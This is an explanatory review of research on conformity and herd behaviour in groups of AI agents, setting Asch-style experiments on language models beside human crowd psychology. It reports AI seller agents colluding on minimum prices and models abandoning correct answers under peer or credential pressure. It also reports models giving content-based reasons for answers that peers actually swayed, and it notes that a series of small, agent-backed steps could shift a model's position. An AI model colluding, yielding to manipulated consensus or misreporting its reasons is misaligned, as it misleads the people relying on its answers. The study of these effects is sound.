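# Herd behaviour and collective single-mindedness in networks of AI agents

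## Crowds, reference groups and networks of AI agents

Herd behaviour is the tendency of individuals in a group to choose what others before them chose and to give little weight to their own information. Psychologists, sociologists and economists have studied it in people for more than a century, in riots, juries, fashions and financial markets. It is now a question for AI programs too, because they work in groups, read one another's answers and act on what others have done. A related question is whether such a group can become single-minded, that is, behave as if it had one set of beliefs and one purpose.

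When a thousand programs give the same answer, their agreement is worth little more than a single opinion if 999 of them copied the first, or if all thousand are copies of one program with one blind spot. A reader will still tend to take it as a thousand confirmations.

### Agents, instances and peers

A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is an AI model run in a loop with tools and instructions so that it can take actions towards a task. It reads the task, runs a command or a web search, reads the result and continues. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop".

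A model is a very large file of numbers, called its weights. An operator can load the same file as many times as the hardware allows, and each running copy is an instance. Apart from some randomness in how a model picks its words, instances with the same weights differ only in what they have read. An instance's context is the text it has in front of it when it answers, made up of its instructions, the results of its earlier actions and any messages from others. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) lists only three things that distinguish one agent from another: the context, the underlying model and the scaffolding, which is the code and tools around the model.

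One agent can influence another only by changing what is in the other's context. This is usually text, so it doesn't include tone of voice or facial expressions unless somebody writes them down. A few experimental systems pass a model's internal numbers instead of text.

An agent's peers are the other agents whose answers or actions it can observe and which have no authority over it. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a team in which one lead agent assigned work to 999 helpers. The helpers were one another's peers, but the lead was not their peer because it had authority over them. A helper that did what the lead told it was therefore following an instruction rather than conforming to its peers.

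In September 2026 mathematicians at OpenAI set about 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, and the agents solved a problem that had carried a million-dollar prize since 2000. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* gives the number of agents, as does Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), which attributes it to OpenAI's executives. The agents sent 2.7 million messages while solving the problem, according to an OpenAI post that the software developer Simon Willison quotes. That averages about 270 messages per agent.

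Agents communicate most directly through messages, but they also communicate through shared resources. Each of the thousand agents in Martin's account worked on its own isolated machine with no internet access. They shared only a repository of files, which held the mathematical proof they were writing, and a database in which they claimed tasks, left notes and logged finished work. Anthropic's researchers gave other groups of agents a forum. The channel that carries the least information is a count of what others chose, such as the votes on a post, the downloads of a software package, or a line in the prompt reporting that 70 of 100 peers picked option A. A count doesn't include the reasons for those choices, so an agent that reads it has no reasoning to check.

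Agents may not make much use of a communication channel even when they have one. Anthropic's researchers told groups of up to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game in 12 hours, using a forum and a shared repository if they wished. Agents running on Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, two of the newer models, avoided getting in one another's way mostly by keeping to their own files. Only agents running on Sonnet 5, the most recent of the five models tested, worked heavily on shared files and still got their changes accepted.

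### What psychologists learned about crowds

The French writer Gustave Le Bon gave the best-known early account of crowd behaviour in *Psychologie des foules* (1895), translated as *The Crowd*. He held that a person in a crowd loses his separate personality and that the crowd acquires a mind of its own, cruder than the minds of its members. He attributed this to anonymity, which removes the sense of responsibility, to the contagion of feelings from one person to the next, and to a suggestibility close to hypnosis.

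Later researchers rejected the "group mind", partly on logical grounds. Floyd Allport, an American psychologist, argued in 1924 that only individuals have nervous systems, and that attributing a riot to the mind of the crowd only names what needs explaining. Real crowds also did not behave as Le Bon had described. Stephen Reicher, a British social psychologist, studied the 1980 riot in the St Pauls district of Bristol and found that the crowd attacked the police and certain buildings, left others alone, and did not carry the fight beyond the neighbourhood. The rioters shared an idea of who they were and whom they opposed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that people lose their sense of self in a crowd.

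Meanwhile psychologists had moved to the laboratory, where they could study one person at a time. Solomon Asch began his line experiments at Swarthmore College in 1951. He put one real participant in a room with seven actors posing as participants. Each person looked at a line on a card and said aloud which of three other lines matched it in length, and the real participant spoke last. The correct answer was obvious, but on 12 of the 18 rounds the actors all gave the same wrong answer.

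People who judged the lines alone erred less than 1 per cent of the time. Participants who faced the actors gave a wrong answer on about a third of the 12 rounds. An article in The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reports that 76 per cent of participants went along with the actors at least once, more than four in ten did so at least four times, and almost 11 per cent did so ten times or more. The same results can also be read as evidence of independence, since about two thirds of the answers were correct and roughly a quarter of the participants never went along. Asch (1956) emphasised this independence in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, while textbooks have mostly emphasised the conformity.

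The variations are as useful as the main result:

- A single opponent hardly moved anyone, two or three moved people a good deal, and adding more beyond three made no further difference.
- When one of the actors gave the right answer, conformity fell to about 5 per cent.
- When participants wrote their answers down while the actors spoke theirs aloud, conformity fell markedly.

Asch also interviewed people afterwards, and those who had yielded gave different reasons. A few believed the majority's answer was correct. Most had concluded they must be misreading the lines. Others knew the right answer but did not want to stand out.

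In 1955, Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard described that difference as one between informational and normative influence. Informational influence is following others because one takes their choices as evidence of what is true. Normative influence is following them to fit in or avoid disapproval, whatever one believes is true. To distinguish the two, they ran the line task with participants in separate cubicles who answered by pressing a button, so that nobody could tell who had given which answer. Conformity fell but did not disappear, which suggests that fear of disapproval was not its only cause. When the experimenters promised a prize to the groups that made the fewest errors, participants in the same anonymous cubicles conformed a good deal more, even though conforming produced the errors.

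John Turner and his colleagues later objected that even the fear of disapproval explains less than it seems to. Asch's participants had told him they were unsure, and people conform in anonymous settings where nobody can punish them. Turner argued that people expect to see things as others of their own kind do and doubt themselves when they don't, so conformity depends largely on whom they count as their own kind.

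In sociology, a reference group is the group whose standards someone uses to judge themselves or decide how to behave. Herbert Hyman introduced the term in 1942, in a study which found that how people rated their own standing depended on whom they compared themselves with. Robert Merton and Alice Kitt used the idea to explain a surprising result in surveys of American soldiers during the Second World War. Military policemen, who were seldom promoted, were happier with the promotion system than airmen, who were promoted often. The natural explanation is that unpromoted military policemen compared themselves with colleagues who hadn't been promoted either, while unpromoted airmen compared themselves with colleagues who had.

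Harold Kelley pointed out in 1952 that the term "reference group" covered two functions. Some groups set standards for a person and enforce them by giving or withholding acceptance. Others serve only as a point of comparison. The disappointed airman's successful colleagues, for example, did not have to demand anything of him or even know that he existed. One group can serve both functions, as a family or a profession often does.

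### What could carry over to software

Informational influence carries over most easily from human groups to AI agents because it requires no feelings. An agent answers from its context, so if that context includes its peers' answers, they can change its own. This is often appropriate, since a peer may have seen something the agent has not. Models do change their answers in tests like Asch's. PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* quotes researchers as saying that agents that answer almost perfectly alone become highly susceptible to influence once a group disagrees with them.

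Such a shift alone does not show that an agent weighed its peers' answers as evidence. Language models learn by predicting text, and an answer that appears seven times in the context may simply have become the most likely continuation. An agent that weighed the answers as evidence would follow reliable peers more than unreliable ones, and would rely on peers more when the question was hard, as people did when the line task got harder. Anthropic's researchers think every model they tested has the abstract knowledge that consensus need not be evidence, but lacks the disposition to act on it unprompted.

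AI agents might behave as if under normative influence even if they don't fear rejection. Nobody has shown that a model has this fear, and an instance that stops running when its task is over has little to be rejected from. Anthropic's researchers describe agents as having "no reputation to lose" and no colleague who remembers them. But models learn from text by people who did want to fit in, and developers then train them further on human ratings, which can reward agreeableness. An experiment modelled on Deutsch and Gerard's cubicles could test this. An agent would see its peers' answers, and the experimenter would vary whether it expects the peers to see its own. If it conforms less when it expects its answers to stay private, then something in it works like normative influence, whatever the cause.

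One existing result fits neither kind comfortably. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on agents that had to choose between two meaningless options. They came to agree, even though they got no reward for agreeing and the others' choices could not be evidence of a right answer, since there was none.

Kelley's two functions also need separate treatment. An agent could use its peers as a standard of comparison, for instance by stopping work at the point where the others stopped, but only experiments can show whether agents do this. Enforcement is easier to picture, because it can work through the agent's surroundings even if the agent has no feelings. In a shared repository, for example, peers can refuse to merge an agent's changes, so its work goes unused. An agent lacks the upbringing, home community or military unit that can teach a person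 who counts as their own kind. Experiments would have to show whether it follows peers more readily when they carry its own model's name.

Le Bon's idea of a group mind explains AI agents no better than it explained people. Allport's objection to it is weaker for agents, however, because it relied on each member of a crowd having a separate brain, and a thousand instances of one model all run on the same weights. The instances still have separate contexts, so sharing weights does not make them one mind, but the idea needs a fuller rebuttal than it did for people.

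### Three things that look alike

If a hundred agents on a forum all recommend the same piece of software, they may have influenced one another. Perhaps the first few happened to like it and the rest were swayed by their posts. To find out, a researcher needs an independent baseline: the choices the same agents make when they cannot see one another. If influence produced the agreement, the agents should agree less in the baseline.

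Influence can also make agents behave less alike. Anthropic's researchers gave 45 agents an identical prompt, a forum and 15 open-source projects to search for security flaws. The agents built their own tools and came to specialise in different kinds of flaw. Running on Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents that worked separately found 21, and only 12 flaws were found by both. The comparison is loose because the group used about four times as much computation (27 million tokens, the units in which models read and write, against 6.5 million) and could search anywhere, while the separate agents had fixed areas. Within those areas, the two methods did about equally well for the computation used. Still, the agents in the group started with the same prompt and ended up doing different things, probably in large part because they were in contact.

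The hundred agents may instead be copies of one model that would each have recommended the same software alone. In one of Anthropic's runs, 18 of 30 agents that started at the same moment gave a branch of their code the same name. Cutting contact between agents does not reduce this kind of agreement, but using different models might.

The remaining possibility is a group organised to pursue one goal, as Martin's thousand agents were. They had a list of 60 mathematical statements to prove, ending in Fermat's Last Theorem, and they finished in 28.7 hours. From outside, the group looked single-minded, but its members were working on different parts of the proof. Division of labour is a better sign of organisation than sameness, and so is another member taking over when one fails. People set the goal for Martin's agents. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a stranger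 possibility, emergent collective agency, in which a population has abilities or goals "that no single agent possesses".

Real cases can mix explicit agreement, mutual influence and similar reasoning. Anthropic's researchers had three to eight competing agents sell goods, each with the same costs and seeking its own profit. When the sellers had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round, so their messages record the influence. Without the channel, they still matched prices to the penny, using a public board of listings. They may have read one another's prices as signals, or similar models may have worked out the same strategy from the same facts. The matching prices alone are not enough to determine which happened.

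Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) gave an early systematic statement of the concern in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They sorted failures in groups of agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and listed seven factors that make such failures more likely. These factors include emergent agency and network effects, and they placed the correlated failures of similar agents under the latter. They also observed that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, which gives them a lasting incentive to deploy many copies.

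AI agents may act alike because they influence one another, because they are copies of the same model, or because they are organised as a group. Whether they herd, and whether that is dangerous, therefore has to be answered separately for each case, and the remedies differ. Keeping agents from seeing one another's answers addresses influence, but it does not make a hundred copies of the same model any less unanimous. A mixture of models makes shared blind spots less likely, but its members can still follow whichever of them posts first. If the group has a goal of its own, somebody has to find out what the goal is and where it came from.

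## How a single agent gives way to a majority

The simplest case of influence involves only one real agent. An experimenter writes the answers of invented peers into the agent's context and checks whether its own answer changes, much as Asch surrounded one participant with seven actors. The invented peers can't react to the agent, so any change in its answer must come from what it has just read or from chance.

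### The test, step by step

The model first answers a set of questions with no peers in its context. The experimenter then asks the same questions again, adding answers from several peers who all give the same wrong answer. In most of the experiments below, this second run starts afresh, so the model has no record of its first answer. The conformity rate is the share of initially correct answers that change to the majority's wrong answer. If a model gets 200 of 250 questions right alone and switches to the majority's answer on 50 of those 200, its conformity rate is 25 per cent. The rate excludes questions the model got wrong alone, because a wrong answer on those may reflect ignorance rather than conformity.

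*Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts Asch's line task for models that accept images. The model sees three vertical lines labelled A, REFERENCE LINE and B, and the prompt asks whether A or B is as long as the reference. Suppose the correct answer is A, and the model answers A when there are no peers in its context. A second prompt repeats the picture and question, then adds a numbered list of replies from earlier participants, in which the first thinks the answer is B, the second is going with B, and the third believes it is B. The prompt ends by telling the model to give only one letter. If the model now answers B, it has conformed on that item.

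Models compute a probability for every possible next word before they pick one. Bellina and colleagues read those probabilities directly, so they could see the probability of B rise from zero to, say, 30 per cent even when the model would still usually have answered A.

Other researchers use different definitions, which affects the numbers. Some count any wrong answer to a question the model had answered correctly, even if it isn't the majority's answer. Some count every change of answer, including changes for the better, so it is safer to compare results within one experiment than between experiments.

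### How often models yield

Weng, Chen and Wang (2025), in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, tested eleven models on 3,299 multiple-choice questions, mostly puzzles in logic and language. They put the questions in five ways, which they call protocols:

- In Raw, the model answers alone.
- In Correct Guidance, six peers give the right answer before the model's turn.
- In Wrong Guidance, the six peers all give the same wrong answer.
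- In Trust, the peers answer several earlier questions correctly and then give a wrong answer to the one that counts.
- In Doubt, the peers get the earlier questions wrong and then give the right answer.

The table gives the percentage of questions that each family's largest model answered correctly alone but wrongly under the protocol.

| Model | Wrong Guidance | Trust | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
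| Gemma 2 27B | 39.7 | 28.4 | 66.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 14.7 | 44.4 | 69.9 |
| Qwen2 72B | 28.9 | 30.5 | 30.0 |
| GPT-4o | 24.4 | 37.9 | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 15.3 | 43.2 |
| Average | 23.5 | 31.3 | 47.2 |

A record of right answers made the peers more persuasive to four of the five models. The models had to work out for themselves which earlier answers were right.

Weng and colleagues call all three figures conformity rates, but in the Doubt column the peers were right, so a model that answered wrongly was departing from them. They interpret this as distrust of peers who had erred before. Alternatively, a context full of wrong answers may simply make another wrong answer more likely.

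Bellina and colleagues tested twelve open models with between 3 and 34 billion weights on lines, colours and counts of dots. They kept only the images that a model always got right alone, so every error in the second run was new. As they raised the number of wrong replies to ten, most models made more errors, and some were eventually wrong almost every time. For a few of the larger models, the error rate levelled off after three or four wrong replies, as it had for Asch's participants.

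Other tests produce far lower figures. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) showed twelve open models seven unanimous wrong answers on nine tasks, and counted only switches to the majority's answer. The average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. One small model reached 40.8 per cent, and no other exceeded 16.9. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) reports rates indistinguishable from zero for every model when nothing in the prompt identified the experiment as Asch's. Because results range from almost no conformity to almost total conformity, a conformity rate describes a model's behaviour in a particular test rather than a fixed trait of the model.

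Most of these models are old or small. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested six recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They had each model fill in the blank in a sentence 100 times to measure how often it chose each word. For example, GPT-6 Luna most often wrote "relentless" in a sentence about the destruction of the rainforest. They then offered each model pairs of words in a multiple-choice question, first with no peers and then after other participants had all picked the word that the model chose less often.

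When the model often wrote that word on its own, a single participant raised the word's share by 22 percentage points on average, and ten raised it by 49. The increase with ten participants ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Words the model had never written gained 30 points if they kept the meaning of the sentence, 24 if they kept part of it, and none if they changed it.

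So the newest models still yield, at least when this requires little compromise. Accepting a near-synonym is not an error, whereas Asch's participants had to deny what they saw. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou warn that someone could move a model far from its original position through small, plausible steps, with a few agents supporting each one.

### What makes a model more likely to yield

An agent's uncertainty is the most obvious candidate explanation for why it gives way. In *Herd Behavior*, Cho, Guntuku and Ungar (2025) gave GPT-4o mini a single peer and varied the peer's answer. The model changed its answer 48 per cent of the time when the peer gave the model's second choice, and 29 per cent of the time when the peer gave the model's last choice. It changed most often when it had put little probability on its own answer and a lot on the peer's. Cho and colleagues call the probability on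 the peer's answer "perceived confidence", which is slightly misleading because it measures how plausible the model already found that answer, not how sure the peer sounded.

The model also changed its response more often on subjects where it was less accurate. On school science questions, which it answered correctly 93 per cent of the time alone, it changed its response in 9 per cent of cases when a peer gave the second-ranked answer. On graduate-level science, where it was right 35 per cent of the time, it did so in 58 per cent.

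Bellina and colleagues made their colour task harder in ten steps by bringing the two colours closer together. Conformity rose with difficulty, with a rank correlation of 0.97 (1 is perfect). The model's confidence did not predict conformity once they controlled for difficulty. This null result is weak evidence, because they had already excluded every image that a model did not always get right, which left few cases where a model was really unsure.

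The evidence is mixed on whether a single dissenter weakens a majority's influence. In Asch's experiments, one actor who answered correctly was enough to sharply reduce conformity. Bellina and colleagues found something similar in Qwen2.5 32B, the model they examined most closely. Its conformity dropped markedly when a fifth of the replies were correct and almost vanished when half were. But in one of Weng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2 72B went wrong more often when one of its six peers disagreed with the rest, at about 40 per cent compared with 30 when all six agreed. Soffer and colleagues found that a lone correct peer from the majority's own group made no difference.

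More peers usually mean more conformity, though among the recent models the effect barely grew between five participants and ten. Cho and colleagues found that the margin between the number of peers who agreed with the model and the number who disagreed was a better predictor of whether it would change its answer than either number alone. The model followed this margin more closely when it read a count or a percentage than when it read the same answers one by one. It also changed its answer more often when it read the disagreeing answers first, although the order should not matter.

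Agents are more persuasive when they give reasons than when they give only answers. On factual questions, GPT-4o mini changed its answer 30 per cent of the time when peers explained their answers and 21 or 22 per cent when they did not. This can help a group reach the right answer. Cho and colleagues had groups of five agents answer hard questions and counted a success only if all five ended on the right answer. Groups succeeded 18 per cent of the time when the format of the peers' answers varied at random. They succeeded 29 per cent of the time when the peers gave reasons, were described in the prompt as having graduate degrees, and appeared with the dissenters first. Some of that gain probably came from writing out any reasoning at all, since agents that reasoned step by step without seeing one another reached 23 per cent.

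Larger models tend to conform less. Under Wrong Guidance, the rate for Qwen2 fell from 95.3 per cent in the version with 7 billion weights to 28.9 per cent in the version with 72 billion, and Llama 3 showed a similar drop. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also reports less herding in more capable models. Bellina and colleagues write in their abstract that larger models conform less on simple tasks, but in their discussion they describe comparable patterns at every size. Step-by-step reasoning also helps, and in Soffer and colleagues' tests it cut the average from 13.3 to 6.7 per cent.

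Bellina and colleagues tie several of these factors together with social impact theory, which the American psychologist Bibb Latané proposed for people in 1981:

conformity = f(N, S, I)

N is the number of people exerting influence, S is their strength, such as their authority, and I is their immediacy, or how close they are in space, time or social terms. All three affected conformity. Calling the participants scientists raised it, and describing their replies as coming from some metres away or some minutes earlier lowered it, by up to about 30 per cent in some models. A few metres can't mean much to a program with no location, so here the models are probably reproducing a pattern from human writing. The formula is also easy to satisfy, because it doesn't specify the function f. Latané added that each extra person counts for less than the one before, which is a better fit for the few models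 that levelled off than for the many that did not.

### Wrong peers and right peers

An agent that follows its peers will sometimes follow them to the right answer and sometimes to the wrong one, so the harm depends on whether the two effects balance. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) measures both harmful revision, in which an agent changes a right answer to a wrong one, and useful revision, which is the reverse. Compared with peers who disagreed among themselves, unanimously wrong peers raised harmful revision much more than unanimously right peers raised useful revision.

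This does not appear in two other sets of results. If it held generally, it would be a strong argument against letting agents see one another's answers. Weng and colleagues give detailed figures for seven Qwen and Llama models. In six of them, the share of wrong answers that the model corrected when its peers were right was larger than the share of right answers it abandoned when its peers were wrong. Llama 3 70B corrected 35.9 per cent of its wrong answers and abandoned 14.7 per cent of its right ones.

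The other set comes from two of the same researchers, Hu and Qu (2026), whose *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* drew on the same pool of questions and also included a group split three against three. When six numbered people went from split to unanimous, harmful revision rose by 21 points, from 36.5 to 57.4 per cent, and useful revision rose by 30, from 25.4 to 55.5. With a panel of experts, harmful revision rose by 40 points and useful revision by 45. Whether unanimity increases harmful or useful revision more seems to depend on the models and the prompts.

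A model that is usually right on its own can lose more from wrong peers than it gains from right ones, even if it follows both at the same rate. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly alone and adopts its peers' unanimous answer half the time, whether or not that answer is right. It would lose 40 correct answers if its peers were always wrong, but gain only 10 if they were always right.

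### What remains when nobody is speaking

In all these tests, the model is told that other participants exist, and the same answer appears several times in its context. Hu and Qu separated these two changes by removing the other participants and keeping the repeated answer.

The experiment used six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. Each model answered a question, read a short block of text, and then answered again with its first answer still in the context. In the main version, the block stated a wrong answer six times, always whichever wrong option the model had considered most likely. The table gives the share of correct answers that the models then abandoned.

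| Text before the second answer | Correct answers abandoned |
|---|---|
| A request to double-check | 10.3% |
| Six neutral reminders, such as to read carefully | 19.7% |
| Six lines naming an option that did not exist | 15.2% |
| "The answer is X" six times, with no speaker | 66.5% |
| The same from six numbered people | 57.4% |
| Six named people in a conversational tone | 66.8% |
| A panel of expert professors | 79.4% |

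Attributing the bare statement to anonymous people made it less effective. Adding names and a chatty tone restored its effect to the level of the bare statement, and only the expert panel clearly exceeded that level. The result held when Hu and Qu paraphrased the six lines, when they pushed a random wrong option, and when they hid the list of options. In a separate comparison on two of the models, one unattributed line overturned 91.6 per cent of correct answers, while one named speaker overturned 51.3 per cent.

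A flat statement that the answer is X, placed right after the model's own answer, could read as a correction from whoever wrote the prompt, so the model may still be responding to a speaker. Hu and Qu tried to rule this out by changing the text's stated source. Presented as a "corrupted log", it still overturned 67.7 per cent of correct answers. In another test on the same two models, the bare statement overturned 97 per cent, and the same words labelled as an unrelated random string overturned 52 per cent. The drop suggests that the models weigh the text as evidence to some extent. But a careful reader would give a random string no weight, so the remaining 52 per cent looks more like the result of words becoming more likely to reappear once they are in the context.

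Even when a model gave its first answer a probability of more than 99 per cent, the text with no speaker overturned at least half of the correct answers. After switching, the models gave the wrong answer a probability of 92 per cent on average, so an operator could not have caught the errors by looking for low confidence. In Qwen2.5, the one family that Hu and Qu tested at three sizes, the largest version was the easiest to sway.

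Hu and Qu conclude that researchers should first measure this baseline without speakers and attribute to the peers only what they add to it. That is good advice, but it assumes that the effects of the words and the speakers simply add up. The numbered people made the words weaker, which suggests that they don't. Hu and Qu also tested models that are small by current standards. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou did not include a version without participants, so their experiment can't show how much of the shift in recent models would remain under this control.

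Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, reach a similar view in a different way. Larger groups influenced their models more, but the group's credibility label had the largest effect, which they interpret as a learned rule of thumb about expertise. Their models faced no social penalty for disagreeing.

### Whether an audience makes a difference

If an agent conforms because of normative influence, and not only because it is sensitive to repeated words, it should conform more when others can see its answer. Researchers can test this by varying whether others can see the answer while keeping the peers' answers fixed.

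In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) placed each of six models in an imaginary meeting of twenty that had to vote on whether to display a banana or an apple, a question with no right answer. They told the model that it privately preferred one fruit and that several colleagues preferred the other. They then described the ballot as either anonymous or open, with names visible to everyone. They ran each condition 120 times and swapped the fruits to cancel out any general preference for one of them.

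Four of the six models followed their colleagues more often when the vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public vote, but it conformed much more when the prompt added that the vote would affect its later evaluation. Llama 3.1 8B's conformity did not change under any condition, even when its colleagues had seen the room and knew its lighting.

Repeated words can't explain these differences, because the colleagues' opinions were the same in both versions. Hu and Qu never varied who would see the answer, so their experiment could not detect the audience effect that Bito and colleagues found. But the fruit vote doesn't measure how much of the ordinary conformity rate is social. Repeated text can have a large effect and an audience can add to it, so the two papers are compatible even though their titles sound contradictory.

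The audience effect is less impressive if something else could have produced it. The prompt had assigned the preference for apples only a few lines earlier, and giving it up had no consequences. The sentence about evaluation could also have served as a hint about what the experimenter wanted. Bito and colleagues also compared how the two kinds of influence changed one model's internal numbers, and suggest that distinct mechanisms may be at work. But the two conditions added different sentences to the prompt, so some difference inside the model was to be expected anyway.

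Bellina and colleagues offer stronger evidence, because their task had a right answer that the models knew. Using 100 pairs of matching sentences, they told each model either that the other participants would see its answer or that they would not. Most of the twelve models conformed more in public, by nearly 20 per cent for Gemma 3 27B, though a few showed no effect. Deutsch and Gerard made a similar comparison of public and private answers and also found more conformity in public.

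Acting as if under social pressure is different from being under it. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* reports that telling models they were in Asch's experiment left the behaviour of the two Llama models unchanged but completely changed that of gpt-oss-120B. When the prompt also gave gpt-oss-120B an agreeable personality, it gave the majority's wrong answer on 96.7 per cent of the critical trials. It had evidently learned how people are supposed to behave in the experiment and could reproduce that behaviour when prompted. A sentence in the prompt about an audience may be a weaker cue of the same kind.

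Asch could ask his participants why they had yielded. Weng and colleagues asked two models the same question in cases where each had gone along with its peers or been thrown off by them. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B did so in 7 of 260. When Hu and Qu asked their models to justify answers that they had changed after the speakerless text, 95 per cent of the explanations relied on the content of the question, and about 3 per cent cited other people, although the prompt had not mentioned any.

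## Whose example agents follow

In most Asch-style tests on models, the peers are just numbered participants. Among people, conformity depends heavily on who the majority are. In 1990 the psychologist Dominic Abrams and colleagues repeated the line experiment and varied whether the actors belonged to the participant's own group. Participants gave the actors' wrong answer 58 per cent of the time when the actors came from their own group, 8 per cent when they came from another, and 32 per cent when nobody mentioned groups.

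To have anything like a reference group, an agent would have to weigh its peers' answers by who gave them and treat some peers' conduct as a standard for its own. Models clearly weigh answers by their source, though often for bad reasons. It is much less certain whether they take standards from their peers.

### Blue, green, human and GPT

Soffer and colleagues ran a version of Abrams's experiment on their twelve open models, which had followed seven unanimously wrong peers without labels 13.3 per cent of the time. The researchers added a sentence to each model's instructions that placed it in a group, and printed a group label beside each peer's answer. They used three pairs of groups:

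- Group Blue and Group Green, with no explanation of what the colours meant.
- AI assistants and human participants.
- The model's own family, such as Llama, and GPT models.

The table gives the percentage of trials in which the models switched to the wrong answer.

| Who gave the wrong answer | Colours | AI or human | Model family | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peers without labels | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
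| Peers from the model's own group | 16.4 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Peers from the other group | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 7.6 |

The effects run in the same direction as in people, but they are much smaller and come mostly from models discounting outsiders. A majority from the model's own group added only about 3.5 points on average, and for model families the increase could be due to chance. The gap of about 9 points between own-group and outsider majorities is much better supported and appears in all three pairs.

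The colours produced the largest discount, although they carry no information. A Llama model might have some reason to expect GPT models to make different mistakes from its own, but a peer's colour is no guide to its mistakes. So the models were not estimating how reliable each group was. Soffer and colleagues suspect that the models learned the habit from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt strangers.

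Human majorities were an exception, since the models followed them about as often as they followed unlabelled peers. Training that rewards deference to people might explain this. Soffer and colleagues also suggest a simpler explanation, that models already assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, so the label added no information.

In another version, one of the seven peers gave the correct answer. This ally had no effect when it belonged to the same group as the majority. When the majority came from the model's own group and the ally from the other, conformity rose to 21.4 per cent, compared with 16.7 per cent when all seven agreed on the wrong answer. The models also followed a wrong majority of AI assistants slightly more often when a human gave the right answer (20.0 per cent) than when nobody did (17.4 per cent). Soffer and colleagues worry about cases such as a human reviewer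 objecting to a piece of code after several AI reviewers have approved it.

Most of this went away when the models reasoned step by step before answering. The rates were then 8.1 per cent for a majority from the model's own group, 5.6 per cent for a majority from the other group, and 6.7 per cent for peers without labels. Many agents now reason before they act, so the lower figures probably describe them better. But operators sometimes limit reasoning to save money, and group labels are easy to add.

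### A badge of safety

Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with safety credentials. In one wording, peers were either "safety-aligned", meaning trained and evaluated to follow human safety guidelines, or unaligned. In the other, they were either "safety-audited", meaning certified against the safety policy of the system they worked in, or unaudited. The researchers separately varied whether the wrong majority had the credential, whether the correct ally (if there was one) had it, and whether the model itself had it, lacked it or was told nothing about its own standing.

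The table gives the percentage of trials in which the models switched to the wrong answer, averaged over the two wordings. All the models answered without reasoning. The rate was 13.3 per cent when seven unlabelled peers gave the wrong answer.

| Wrong majority | Correct ally | Model has credential | Model told nothing | Model lacks credential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has credential | None | 23.5 | 19.6 | 18.9 |
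| Has credential | Has credential | 20.6 | 16.8 | 16.5 |
| Has credential | Lacks credential | 35.8 | 28.6 | 23.8 |
| Lacks credential | None | 2.9 | 6.2 | 11.8 |
| Lacks credential | Has credential | 0.4 | 1.7 | 7.4 |
| Lacks credential | Lacks credential | 2.9 | 6.4 | 11.4 |

A credential influenced the models much more than a colour did. Models with the credential followed a wrong majority 23.5 per cent of the time when its members had it too, and 2.9 per cent when they didn't. The questions covered subjects such as school science and logic, and a safety audit doesn't show that a peer knows any science. The credential was also only stated in the prompt, and the models couldn't check it.

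Models described as unaudited followed an audited majority 22.9 per cent of the time, but models described as unaligned followed an aligned majority only 14.9 per cent of the time, close to the rate for unlabelled peers. Soffer and colleagues conclude that a credentialed majority keeps conformity high whatever the model is told about itself, but their results support this only for the audit wording. With the alignment wording, the tendency to follow a credentialed majority and the tendency to follow an outside group less seem to have roughly cancelled out.

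In the table's strangest result, conformity rose by 12 points, to 35.8, when one of seven credentialed peers, all of them wrong, was replaced with an uncredentialed peer who was right. It rose even though the wrong answer now had less support and the right answer had more. Conformity also rose when the model itself lacked the credential and so had the same standing as the peer who was right.

The increase suggests that the models counted the ally's support against the answer it gave, as if an answer that only the outsider gives must be wrong. Soffer and colleagues describe the model as discarding a correct message along with its messenger, but if the models had merely ignored the ally, the rate should have stayed about the same. Counting the ally's support against an answer might make sense when the ally is "unaligned" and could be trying to mislead, but it makes little sense when the ally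 is "unaudited", which only means that nobody has certified it. The two wordings gave almost the same result (35.9 and 35.7 per cent).

Developers' published guidance may not help much here. Soffer and colleagues point out that documents such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's explain which agents a model should take instructions from, but not how much weight to give another agent's answer when it differs from the model's own.

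### Experts, friends and bosses

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj compared sources that readers might have better reasons to rank. They asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them that up to nine friends, domain experts or other language models had all given the same answer. That answer was right half of the time for each type of source.

When nine experts were wrong, the models gave the experts' answer on 36.5 per cent of reading questions, 39.0 per cent of questions that needed several steps of reasoning, and 63.9 per cent of moral judgements. When nine other language models were wrong, the models gave their answer on 16.0, 15.5 and 38.7 per cent. Friends had about the same influence as the other language models. These percentages include questions that the models would have got wrong anyway. When they answered alone, the models got 10 to 12 per cent of the reading questions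 wrong, so the nine other language models can have misled them on only a few per cent more.

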